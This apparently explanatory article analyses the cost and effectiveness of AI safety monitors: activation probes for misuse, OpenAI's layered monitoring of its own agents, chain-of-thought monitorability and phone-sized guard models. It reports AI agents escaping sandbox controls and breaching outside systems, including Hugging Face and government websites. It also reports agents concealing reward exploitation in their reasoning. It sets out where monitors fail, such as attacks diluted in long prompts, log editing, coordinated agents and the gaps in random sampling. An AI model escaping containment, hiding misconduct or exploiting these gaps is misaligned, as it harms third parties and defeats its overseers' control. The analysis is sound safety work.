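Suppose a linear probe scores every token of an attack request at +4 and every harmless token at −4. A 100-token attack on its own averages +4, which is a 98% probability of harm. If the same request sits in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the length of Google's long test prompts, the average is

(100 × 4 + 899,900 × (−4)) / 900,000 ≈ −3.999

This is a probability of 1.8%, almost the same as for a prompt with no attack. In Google's tests, a linear probe that averaged its scores missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

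An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A small neural network first converts each token's activations into a shorter list, y_j for token j, and then

score = Σ e^(q · y_j) × (v · y_j) / Σ e^(q · y_j)

Training finds two lists of numbers, v and q. The product v · y_j is token j's score, and q · y_j determines how much that score counts. This weighting helps, but not enough for very long prompts. If each attack token in the example had 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the attack would still make up only 10% of the total weight, and the overall score would be −3.2. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks.

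Taking the highest score instead of an average removes the dilution but causes false alarms. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, independently of the others, a prompt of n tokens sets it off with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

This is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. Real tokens aren't independent, but the tests showed the same pattern. When the researchers judged prompts by an attention probe's highest token scores, the probe caught all the long attacks but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

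The design they selected for further experiments combines the two methods. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. The averaging reduces the effect of one odd token, like the 16-token averaging in Anthropic's training, and taking the highest result prevents harmless text outside the window from diluting an attack. The design needs little memory while running because it keeps only the last ten tokens' scores and the highest result so far.

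| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 44.0% |
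| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe (ten-token windows) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

In the last row, Gemini itself classifies each prompt by following written instructions, without special training. The moving average, the method from Anthropic's 2025 study, appears to detect attacks well, but it also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. Google may have understated what linear probes can do, because Kramár and colleagues had tuned their training settings for larger probes. On public datasets, their linear probe did much worse than an earlier study's simple classifier.

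Monitors that use far more compute can also miss short harmful passages in long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model than Flash, missed 55% of the long attacks. *LongGuard* (2026) found the same weakness in guard models, whose average recall fell from 76% to 25% as harmless filler lengthened the input from about 250 tokens to 32,000. Repeating the unsafe text instead of adding filler raised recall at 32,000 tokens by 42 percentage points, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length.

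### What training on long prompts costs

Training the attention probe on long prompts cut the share of long attacks it missed from 88% to 1.3%. But this training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' fast memory. The researchers had to write special software to move data in and out continually.

This work doesn't recur with every request, so a company of Google's size could manage it for one probe. But Google has to repeat it for each new model, and the amount of work grows with the number of designs researchers try. Kramár and colleagues searched through about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs.

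The selected probe trained only on short prompts, which avoids the extra resources needed to train on long ones, and it still missed just 3% of long attacks. AlphaEvolve's best design also trained on short prompts and missed 4.8%, although the search used some long prompts to choose between candidates. The percentages suggest that the test contained 231 long attacks, of which the selected probe missed 7 and Gemini Flash missed 14. That difference is too small to show that the probe is better than Flash on long prompts, but the probe is clearly better than the plain attention probe, which missed 203.

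### Conversations and jailbreaks

A better way of combining token scores helped less with detecting multi-turn attacks, conversations that begin innocently and turn malicious over several messages. The selected probe missed 26% of them, three times its miss rate on short attacks. Only 41 of its 3,175 training examples were such conversations. Unlike an attack buried in a long prompt, a multi-turn attack may contain no single passage that looks dangerous alone, which makes it harder to detect with a probe that evaluates ten tokens at a time.

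Gemini Flash missed only 13.5% of multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless conversations about security, while the probe flagged 11%. It may have missed fewer attacks partly because it flags conversations more readily. Other researchers have also had trouble detecting attacks in conversations. A detector in *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) had a recall of 79% on its own test conversations but flagged only 17% of the attacks in an outside collection. Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model, flagged 35% of the same attacks.

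To test its monitors against known jailbreaks, Google applied publicly available techniques to its test attacks. Kramár and colleagues report that every method missed at least 1% of the resulting prompts, though the attention probe scored by its highest tokens missed 0.8%. That probe also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, which is too many for any operator to use it. A miss means that the prompt got past the monitor, but Gemini might still have refused to answer.

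Spending more on the monitor didn't solve this problem. The selected probe missed 2.4% of the known jailbreaks, while Gemini Flash missed 8.7% and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 10.6%. The language models did better than the probe against attacks that another AI had rewritten to look less suspicious. The probe missed 42% of those, Pro 34%, and the cheaper Flash 21%. The researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

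### Sending uncertain cases to Gemini

Google's cascade uses two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Gemini classifies the rest. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, sends everything suspicious to the large guard and never blocks anything on its own.

Kramár and colleagues compare monitors by a weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe has an error of 2.64% and Gemini Flash 2.04%, but the probe costs over 10,000 times less to run. (Applying the stated weights to the published rates gives about 4.2% and 3.1%, so the totals are best read as a ranking.) Kramár and colleagues also say that their best probes outperform the language models, which contradicts these figures. The selected probe did have a lower error than Gemini Flash,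 0.88% against 1.32%, under an earlier weighting that counted a missed attack a fifth as much as the later one does. Whether the probe is as good as Gemini therefore depends on how an operator weighs missed attacks against false alarms.

The cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide and overlap. In one place the paper says the cascade defers 8% of prompts to Flash, and in another about 3%, apparently for the same settings. It also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost. If deferred prompts are of average length, deferring 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt, and deferring 3% about a thirty-third. The fiftieth may describe a cascade that defers less than 3%, or one whose deferred prompts are shorter than average.

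In this system, Flash is both the monitored model and the second-stage monitor. The paper suggests that a monitor about as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of the service. If checking every prompt with Flash did that, the cascade's overhead would be 2% to 8%. Anthropic's production system has an overhead of about 1%.

Deferring more prompts to Flash than the best setting did increased the error, because Flash's answer then replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was more often right. Using Pro instead of Flash also gave worse results at every level of spending. The paper doesn't separately report the cascade's misses on jailbreaks. That figure would be useful because, as *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) points out, a probe can be confident when it is wrong, and those cases never reach Flash.

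Google has used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini, but the error rates all come from test sets. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding requests, about 14 times Anthropic's refusal rate on live traffic. Coding requests resemble cyberattacks more than most traffic does, so the probe's false positive rate on all of Gemini's traffic could be lower.

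### A separate test on open models

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The probes are meant to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, where the model's answer could have serious consequences. This category includes misuse, but most of the conversations in it are legitimate. The probes read layer 31 of the model's 80 layers. They were trained on about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and then tested on six outside datasets.

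They estimated that an attention probe needs 2 × 8,192, or 16,384, operations per token, since this Llama model has 8,192 activations per layer. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, roughly a million times as many. By the paper's own counting rule, the probe's figure should be twice as high, because the probe multiplies each activation by two weights and adds up both sets of results. The ratio is then about 500,000, so the probe still needs far less computation than the monitor. Neither ratio includes the computation that produces the activations.

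Counting operations leaves out the time a computer spends moving data and coordinating the work. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) measured the slowdown from running 1,000 small activation-based classifiers at once in vLLM, a program for serving language models. The server kept 97–98% of its normal throughput.

McKenzie and colleagues' probe was about as accurate overall as monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor detected 55%. The researchers conclude that neither could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They suggest using the probe as a first filter with a false positive rate of 20–40%, which would catch many more high-stakes conversations. The second monitor would then have to run on at least a fifth of harmless traffic, so its compute use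 would fall by a factor of five at most. In their own cascades, the researchers typically matched a stronger monitor's accuracy with a third to a half of its compute, a much smaller saving than Google's.

Probes that used the highest score or the highest-scoring window did worse here than probes that averaged over the whole text, the reverse of Google's result on long prompts. The conversations were at most about 4,000 tokens long, and whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its text. The best design therefore depends on the traffic, and a developer who chooses a probe using short test data may pick one that does badly on long prompts.

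McKenzie and colleagues also found that adding just 32 labelled examples from the kind of traffic the probe would monitor significantly reduced the performance loss from distribution shift. With more examples, the probe outperformed Llama 3.3 70B acting as a separate monitor. But the operator has to collect and label those examples, which is difficult for attacks that nobody has noticed yet.

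## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI also runs monitors that look for misbehaviour by the model itself, which developers call misalignment, whereas Anthropic's classifiers and Google's probes look for people who misuse a model. An agent might deceive the people it works for, act without authorisation or cheat on an evaluation. The monitors cover OpenAI's agents while they write code, take tests or go through training inside the company. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute it covers, about twenty times the overhead Anthropic reports for its classifiers on Claude Opus 4.

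OpenAI's monitors have more to read because they watch agents that may work for hours or days. A request for help with a weapon can fit into one message, but each of an agent's steps can look harmless on its own. OpenAI has concluded that checks on single actions no longer reveal what such an agent is trying to achieve, so a monitor has to follow the whole trajectory, meaning everything the agent writes and does on a task.

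### How the coverage grew

In March 2026, OpenAI was using its language model GPT-5.4 to monitor the coding agents used by its own staff. Over five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 trajectories. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet measure with confidence how many cases the monitor missed on real traffic, so the low alert rate could reflect either rare misbehavior or missed cases.

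OpenAI's monitor covered more than 99.9% of its internal coding agents' activity, and most of the rest was in custom or local deployments, according to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. That figure doesn't include agents OpenAI runs in other settings. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was not running misalignment monitors in those tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

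OpenAI admitted on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of its most advanced models and on frontier reinforcement learning (RL) runs, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The company had considered these its riskiest workloads.

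The August rules require monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. They add a stricter rule for Astra, the more powerful model that OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities, and it then required monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools, including outside training and testing. (Some press coverage, such as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, describes this as all use of Astra, but OpenAI limits the rule to use with tools.)

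By the end of October OpenAI had extended the system again:

| Date | What OpenAI monitored | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Mainly internal deployments of frontier models and frontier RL runs | Some tool-using runs, including the tests where the incident began |
| 18 August 2026 | All RL training and evaluations with tools at Sol level or above, and all use of Astra with tools | No requirement for weaker models or for runs without tools |
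| 29 October 2026 | All RL runs, evaluations and tool-using environments at Astra level or above, most workloads of models above GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal traffic of the coding agent Codex | Some workloads of models below Astra, and part of customers' use |

Diario TI and The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* describe the extent of OpenAI's monitoring in October. OpenAI monitors all workloads only for models from Astra upwards, and "most" workloads for the group below. GPT-5.6 Sol is presumably in that lower group, although the August rules required monitoring of all Sol's training and evaluations with tools. The two descriptions are consistent if the unmonitored workloads involve no tools.

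### What the 20% estimate measures

OpenAI puts the overhead of monitoring its agents at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". For every 100 units of inference compute the agents use, the monitors use about 20 more.

If the monitors use 20 units of compute for every 100 the monitored agents use, they take 20 units out of 120, or a sixth, of a cluster that runs nothing else. Their share of a real cluster is smaller, because it also does other work. Some readers have mistaken the figure for a fifth of OpenAI's computers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the monitoring as dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to policing other models.

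RL training, for example, includes much computation besides inference. The model first attempts many tasks, which is inference, and a training program then adjusts the model's weights according to the rewards. If the attempts took 60% of a run's compute, a 20% overhead on them would add 12% to the run. Likewise, if 30% of OpenAI's compute went to monitored inference, monitoring would raise the company's total by 6%. The 60% and 30% figures are invented, because OpenAI hasn't said what share of its compute it monitors, as The Next Web points out. In an interview quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said only that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

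OpenAI says the overhead also varies substantially between workloads. An average of 20% could mean that nearly every run has an overhead close to 20%, or that 90 units of ordinary work have an overhead of 5% and 10 units of suspicious or dangerous work have an overhead of 155% (4.5 + 15.5 = 20 units of overhead per 100 units of work). Another company can't use the average to predict its own overhead unless it knows how similar its agents' work is to OpenAI's.

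The estimate excludes engineering, staff and lost time. OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended the monitoring, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It says the stricter isolation of its research computers is a source of "great cost and delays". For a company competing to release models quickly, two lost weeks may matter more than the extra chips. A spokesperson said customers won't pay for the monitoring, because it is an internal research expense.

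By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of coding-agent inference a day at the prices the company charges customers. If the 20% estimate applied to this traffic, monitoring that researcher's agents would cost roughly $120 a day at the same prices, and OpenAI's own cost would be lower.

Searching for misconduct after the fact is also expensive. Since September, OpenAI has been searching old records for outside systems that its agents entered without permission, which reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day (The Indian Express, *When AI agents slip the leash*). At $120 each, that would pay for monitoring about 4,200 researchers' agents. The comparison is loose because monitoring would not have prevented every incident, but a company that does not monitor its agents may only be delaying the expense.

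### Four layers, from probes to network logs

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the system as a cascade of four automated layers, followed by people. The fullest press account is NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking*.

The first layer, Layer 0, consists of probes. OpenAI has set them to catch as many cases as possible, which causes extra false alarms.

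In layer 1, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. The reviewing model gets the same context that the agent had when it acted, which helps it distinguish forbidden steps from permitted ones.

For frontier RL runs and Codex, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn, when the agent finishes responding to an instruction. It also runs whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The second rule is sensible because a summary may omit details that would have revealed misconduct.

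Frequent reviews can use a lot of compute. Suppose an agent's conversation grows by 5,000 tokens a turn for 20 turns. It ends up 100,000 tokens long, but a reviewer that starts from the beginning every time reads

5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050,000 tokens

That is more than ten times the length of the conversation. The operator can avoid most of this work by storing the reviewer's earlier computation, but that uses memory, which is also scarce. A reviewer that reads only recent turns needs less computation, but it may miss a plan that develops slowly.

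Less frequent reviews mean that misbehavior is detected later. A single turn can last a long time if the agent works alone, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for RL runs and Codex. An agent that misbehaved just after a check could then continue for up to half an hour before the next one.

When the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over in layer 2. It can read the monitored agent's full history across several context windows, look up what an evaluation was for, reconstruct the order of events and run code in a sandbox to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security, which looks for emergencies such as a sandbox escape, and for alignment, which looks for behaviour that deserves research even if it poses no immediate danger.

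Layer 3 compares the agent's conversation with outside evidence, such as network logs, system measurements and records of previous incidents. It runs on sensitive workloads, including Codex, evaluations and RL runs. On other workloads, the layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly. An agent may leave an action out of its written reasoning, but network logs can still show the connection. This makes layer 3 the best protection against an agent that hides its intentions, if the agent can't alter the logs.

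High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically. Under the August rules, the teams have 30 minutes to show that a highest-priority alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company therefore accepts some needless interruptions, another drawback of false alarms that the 20% figure doesn't include.

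Chetan Arora, of Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitors are particularly likely to miss slow, persistent attempts and coordination visible only across a group of agents. They may also miss an agent that edits its own logs or uses a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. OpenAI's later layers address some of these gaps, since the investigator reads long histories and alignment reviewers compare reports from different cases. But if the earlier reviewer judges each agent's part in a joint plan innocent, no investigator sees any of those parts unless something else flags the traffic.

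The system is asynchronous, so agents keep working while the monitors read. This adds little delay, and training doesn't have to wait for investigations, but a harmful action can take effect before anyone has reviewed it. In March, OpenAI planned to move towards blocking dangerous actions before they happen, which would make the agent wait for the monitor.

When a monitor flags a training attempt, OpenAI also leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data. If flags lowered rewards, training could teach agents to hide misconduct instead of stopping it. The company has seen agents continue to exploit rewards while concealing this in their reasoning. However, an attempt that earns a high reward by cheating still reinforces the cheating unless the reward system catches it separately.

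OpenAI tracks how often flags appear during training and uses them to decide whether to continue or modify the run, according to *How we measure alignment*. This puts much weaker pressure on the model to hide misbehavior than penalizing every flagged attempt would.

OpenAI has adapted the system for selected external deployments of its strongest models. Flagged cases from these deployments don't routinely go to OpenAI's human reviewers, partly for privacy reasons. Where the software supports it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Business customers can also send alerts to their own security staff. The automated part of the monitor may be similar to the one OpenAI uses internally, but each customer has to provide its own human reviewers.

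### Why the riskiest traffic skips the probes

Frontier RL runs and internal Codex traffic go straight to the reviewer in layer 1. NDTV Profit attributes this to the "sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that the probes raise too many alarms on this traffic or miss too much of the misconduct in it.

Probes that flag too much traffic reduce overhead only slightly. Suppose that reviewing all traffic adds 20% overhead, and that the probes add 0.1% and flag 80% of the traffic. Sending only the flagged traffic to the reviewer would bring the total overhead to 0.1% + 0.8 × 20%, or 16.1%. For dangerous work, that reduction of about four percentage points isn't worthwhile, because the reviewer would miss any misconduct in the 20% of traffic that the probes cleared.

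Skipping the probes makes even more sense if they detect too little, because the reviewer never receives what they miss. RL could make this problem worse, since training keeps changing the model's weights and a probe trained on earlier activations may be less accurate on later ones.

OpenAI is spending more compute to avoid the main weakness of a cascade. But it may be losing information, because probes can detect signs of trouble that language models miss, as Cunningham and colleagues found with Claude. Probes also add almost no computation. OpenAI could run them alongside the reviewer and let either one raise an alarm, although investigators would then have more false alarms to check.

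The change also casts doubt on the 20% estimate. In August, OpenAI described a system it required for RL training, which started with probes on every token the model produced. By October, the reviewer was reading all the frontier RL traffic. Unless the reviewer now takes less compute to run, the overhead on that traffic has probably risen, but we can't tell by how much from an August estimate.

### Reviewing a random 5% of what the probes pass

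Where OpenAI uses the probes, it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag. Diario TI reports that the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. Random sampling helps because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing what the misconduct looks like.

Suppose that an agent's work arrives in segments, and that misconduct runs through n of them without setting off the probes. If OpenAI samples each segment independently and the reviewer always recognises misconduct, the chance of catching it at least once is

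P = 1 − 0.95^n

Each segment has a 95% chance of escaping review, and all n of them escape with probability 0.95^n.

| Segments with misconduct | Chance of catching it, perfect reviewer | Chance of catching it, reviewer with 60% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 14 | 51% | 35% |
| 45 | 90% | 75% |

For the last column, the chance of catching a segment falls to 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%, so the formula becomes 1 − 0.97^n. Even this assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent. If an agent can describe its actions in a way that always fools the reviewer, reviewing more segments doesn't help.

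Sampling therefore works much better against long-running misconduct than against a single harmful act, but it is slow even with a perfect reviewer. On average, the first segment of misconduct to be sampled is the 20th. If each segment took ten minutes, the misconduct would last more than three hours on average before the reviewer saw any of it, which is long enough for an agent to do a great deal of damage.

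The sample is more useful as a test of the probes. It is a twentieth of the traffic that the probes cleared, so if the reviewer finds three cases in it, there are probably around 60 in all of that traffic. If a random sample of N segments contains no misconduct, the true rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Out of a million unflagged segments, OpenAI would review 50,000, and finding no misconduct in them would put the rate below 0.006%, or at most about 60 cases in the million. OpenAI couldn't measure this miss rate in March. The calculation counts only misconduct that the reviewer can recognise.

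The price depends on how much traffic the probes already pass on. If they flag a fraction f, the reviewer's share of the traffic becomes

f + 0.05 × (1 − f)

If the probes flag 5% of the traffic, the reviewer reads 9.75% of it, almost twice as much as without the sample. If the probes flagged 50%, the sample would add only 2.5 percentage points. Checking a very selective first stage therefore adds proportionally more to the reviewer's work, though such a stage is also the most likely to need checking.

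### A replay of July and a real alarm in September

OpenAI tested the expanded system on recordings of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to interrupt the agents. The August rules allow 30 minutes for clearing an alert, which is far less than 30 hours.

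The replay shows that the system can recognise the July behaviour, and that OpenAI has closed a serious gap. It is much weaker evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring in response to this one and its engineers knew what had happened. The system may recognise this behaviour without being able to recognise others.

The replay also covers only one case, and a monitor that caught half of such escapes would pass a single replay half the time. One success in one trial rules out only a recall below 5%, at 95% confidence. To show a recall of at least 90%, the monitor would have to catch 29 out of 29 independent incidents that its developers had not used to build it. Nobody has 29 such incidents, which is presumably one reason OpenAI also runs simulated attacks, audits current traffic and has testers try to defeat the monitors.

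The replay also doesn't measure false alarms. The same settings could raise a thousand alerts a day on harmless work, and the test would look equally good. With that many alerts, staff might not have opened the right one. No misalignment monitors were running in July, so the replay can't separate the effect of better monitors from the effect of having any monitors on at all. Diario TI notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation.

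OpenAI's record shows that an alert doesn't guarantee a response. A security tool warned the company on 27 June, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The paging and pausing rules from August may have fixed this, but a replay can't test how people would respond to an alert at night.

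An incident in September provides better evidence, because it happened during live training and nobody had chosen it as a test. A mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, let a model reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. The training run was still going at that point. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune, and resumed on 1 October.

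The September alarm shows that the whole monitoring process, including the people in it, worked at least once. But recall can't be calculated from a list of detected incidents, because the list leaves out undetected ones. Since 23 September, OpenAI has also disclosed unauthorised access to Australian and US government websites and told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of this activity may predate the August rules. The expensive search through old records suggests that the monitors did not flag all of it at the time.

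### The case for concentrating on the most dangerous tasks

A monitor with an overhead of 20%, or even 100%, is practical if a company uses it on a small enough share of its work. This is the argument for using a lot of compute to monitor the few most dangerous tasks, and little or none to monitor the rest.

Suppose that 1% of an operator's tasks account for 90% of the expected harm, and that monitoring can add at most 1% to her compute use. If she monitors all tasks equally, she can run only a small monitor, which might have a recall of 40% and catch 40% of the expected harm. If she monitors only the dangerous tasks, the monitor can use as much compute as the agent itself. With a recall of 90%, it would catch 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the expected harm with the same total overhead.

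Concentrating the expensive monitor on dangerous tasks requires a cheap way to recognise them first. If the sorting finds a share s of the dangerous tasks, the expensive monitor catches 0.81 × s of the expected harm, so concentration beats spreading monitoring evenly only when s is above about 49%. Wrongly treating 1% of the harmless tasks as dangerous also nearly doubles the operator's monitoring bill.

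OpenAI does much of its sorting by facts it knows before the work starts, such as how capable the model is, whether it has tools and whether it is in training. Checking these facts takes almost no compute, and an agent can't get itself into a lower category through what it writes. The August rules have both advantages over a classifier that has to judge each task from its text.

But OpenAI used such facts to rank categories of activity by danger before July too, and it ranked them wrongly. It considered internal deployments and frontier RL runs the most dangerous, but the escape began in evaluations. A more accurate monitor would have made no difference, because OpenAI had not turned on monitoring for evaluations. The current rules cover evaluations, but they can still leave out a category that nobody yet considers dangerous.

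Some tasks also become dangerous only after they start. In the Australian case, OpenAI's agent was supposed to summarise public data on medical spending, but it accessed the website of Medicare, the public health insurer, in ways it wasn't permitted to. Few people would have ranked that task among the riskiest 1%. Arora argues that a monitor can only be as good as the limits it checks against, and many organisations never specify what an agent may do.

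To notice such changes, an operator must monitor every task from start to finish, and only a monitor that uses very little compute can do that at scale. Probes are the natural candidate, but there is little evidence that they work for this purpose. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) points out that the cascades Anthropic and Google tested look for misuse by people. They don't address misalignment, including the possibility that RL teaches a model to evade its probe. The activations when a person asks for help with a cyberattack may be quite different from those when an agent quietly exceeds its permissions.

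I'd call OpenAI's arrangement a reasonable compromise.

OpenAI's monitoring system sends the compute-intensive reviewer everything in the categories that the company considers most dangerous, and relies on probes and random samples for the rest. The system is weakest when OpenAI wrongly places work in the less dangerous categories, because a single harmful act that the probes miss there has only a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer.

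### Paying for reasoning that a monitor can read

The reviewer in layer 1 depends heavily on the agent's chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes how a developer can make that reasoning more informative by switching to a smaller model that reasons for longer. The extra compute this takes is called the "monitorability tax".

In an invented example, a model with 100 billion parameters solves a task in 2,000 tokens, while a model with 30 billion parameters needs 10,000. At two operations per parameter for each token, the larger model needs about 400 trillion operations and the smaller one about 600 trillion, so the tax for using the smaller model is 50%.

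The monitor also has more to read. One with 10 billion parameters would need 40 trillion operations for the short reasoning and 200 trillion for the long. Together, the agent and its monitor go from 440 trillion operations to 800 trillion, an increase of 82%. The monitor's overhead rises from 10% to 33%, but this percentage leaves out the agent's extra 200 trillion operations. OpenAI's 20% estimate would also leave out any such increase in the agent's operations, because it counts only the monitors.

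To decide whether the tax is worth paying, a developer has to measure monitorability. OpenAI has released some of its tests and the code for its measure, called g-mean². In its standard form, this is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. One that flags everything scores zero, despite its perfect recall. The measure is useful for comparing models, but a monitor with a high score can still be impractical, because when misconduct is rare, a 10% false positive rate would give investigators far too many false alarms.

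GPT-6 Astra's model card reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its chain of thought compared with its predecessors, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, so the drop isn't simply due to Astra writing less. Letting Astra reason for longer may not bring monitorability back to Sol's level.

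OpenAI's reviewer may therefore catch less misconduct with the same compute. If recall fell from 80% to 40% while the overhead stayed at 20%, each detected case would take twice as much compute. A stronger reviewer might make up for some of the loss. But extra compute helped the monitors in *Monitoring Monitorability* more when they could read the agent's reasoning, so it will probably help less as the reasoning becomes less informative.

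According to a statement quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI expects that if future models decline in the same way, it would soon have much less confidence that its current systems can detect many kinds of misalignment. The company is studying whether it can reverse the increase in the model's control over its own written reasoning. It is also looking for defences against misconduct that needs no written reasoning, and for alternatives such as monitoring activations.

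OpenAI would then shift spending from reading the agent's reasoning to checking its actions and activations. Layer 3 already compares what the agent wrote with what the network recorded, which is useful even if the agent's reasoning isn't honest. Probes would add little compute, but OpenAI's most sensitive traffic currently bypasses them, so the company would first need probes that work on that traffic.

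Accepting the monitorability tax by using a smaller model that reasons for longer would solve only part of the problem. OpenAI's staff could do this for everyday coding wherever a smaller model is good enough. But a smaller model cannot replace Astra in Astra's own training and evaluations, because Astra is the model that OpenAI needs to train and test.

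## Guard models that run on a phone

OpenAI can add chips to run its monitors, but a guard model on a phone shares memory, a battery and a heat limit with the assistant it watches. Each check drains the battery a little, and when the phone gets hot it slows its processor, which delays both the guard and the assistant. Memory is often the first constraint, because the guard can't run if it doesn't fit.

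### Fitting two models into one memory

The weights of a model take up

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A guard with 1 billion parameters therefore needs 2 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 0.5 GB at 4 bits. Suppose a phone has 8 GB, of which the operating system and open apps occupy 5 GB. An assistant with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits takes another 1.5 GB, which leaves 1.5 GB. The 16-bit guard doesn't fit. The 4-bit guard does, with a memory overhead of 33%. The first version of Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) presented in *Llama Guard*, had 7 billion parameters and would need 3.5 GB even at 4 bits, more than twice as much as the assistant. (The formula covers only the weights. A running model also needs working memory for the text it is processing.)

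Developers compress phone assistants in the same way, which can weaken their training to refuse harmful requests. In an example from *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), a small Qwen model refused a harmful request at 16 bits and answered it at 4 bits. But *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes made models refuse more. Developers can't assume that a compressed assistant still refuses what the original did, so a separate guard is more useful on a phone.

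### How Meta shrank a guard to 440 MB

*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, November 2024) describes a guard that Meta built for phones. Meta started from Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about 1.2 billion parameters. That model uses one large table of weights for both input and output, but Meta's phone software couldn't share the table, so the model effectively had 1.5 billion parameters.

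| Step | Size afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting model at 16 bits | 2.8 GB |
| Remove layers and neurons | 2.1 GB |
| Store most weights at 4 bits | 0.9 GB |
| Store the input table at 4 bits | 0.5 GB |
| Shrink the output layer | 0.4 GB |

The first step was pruning, which removes the parts of a network that contribute least. To find layers they could spare, the researchers compared the activations entering each layer, x_in, with those leaving it, x_out:

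similarity = (x_in · x_out) / (|x_in| × |x_out|)

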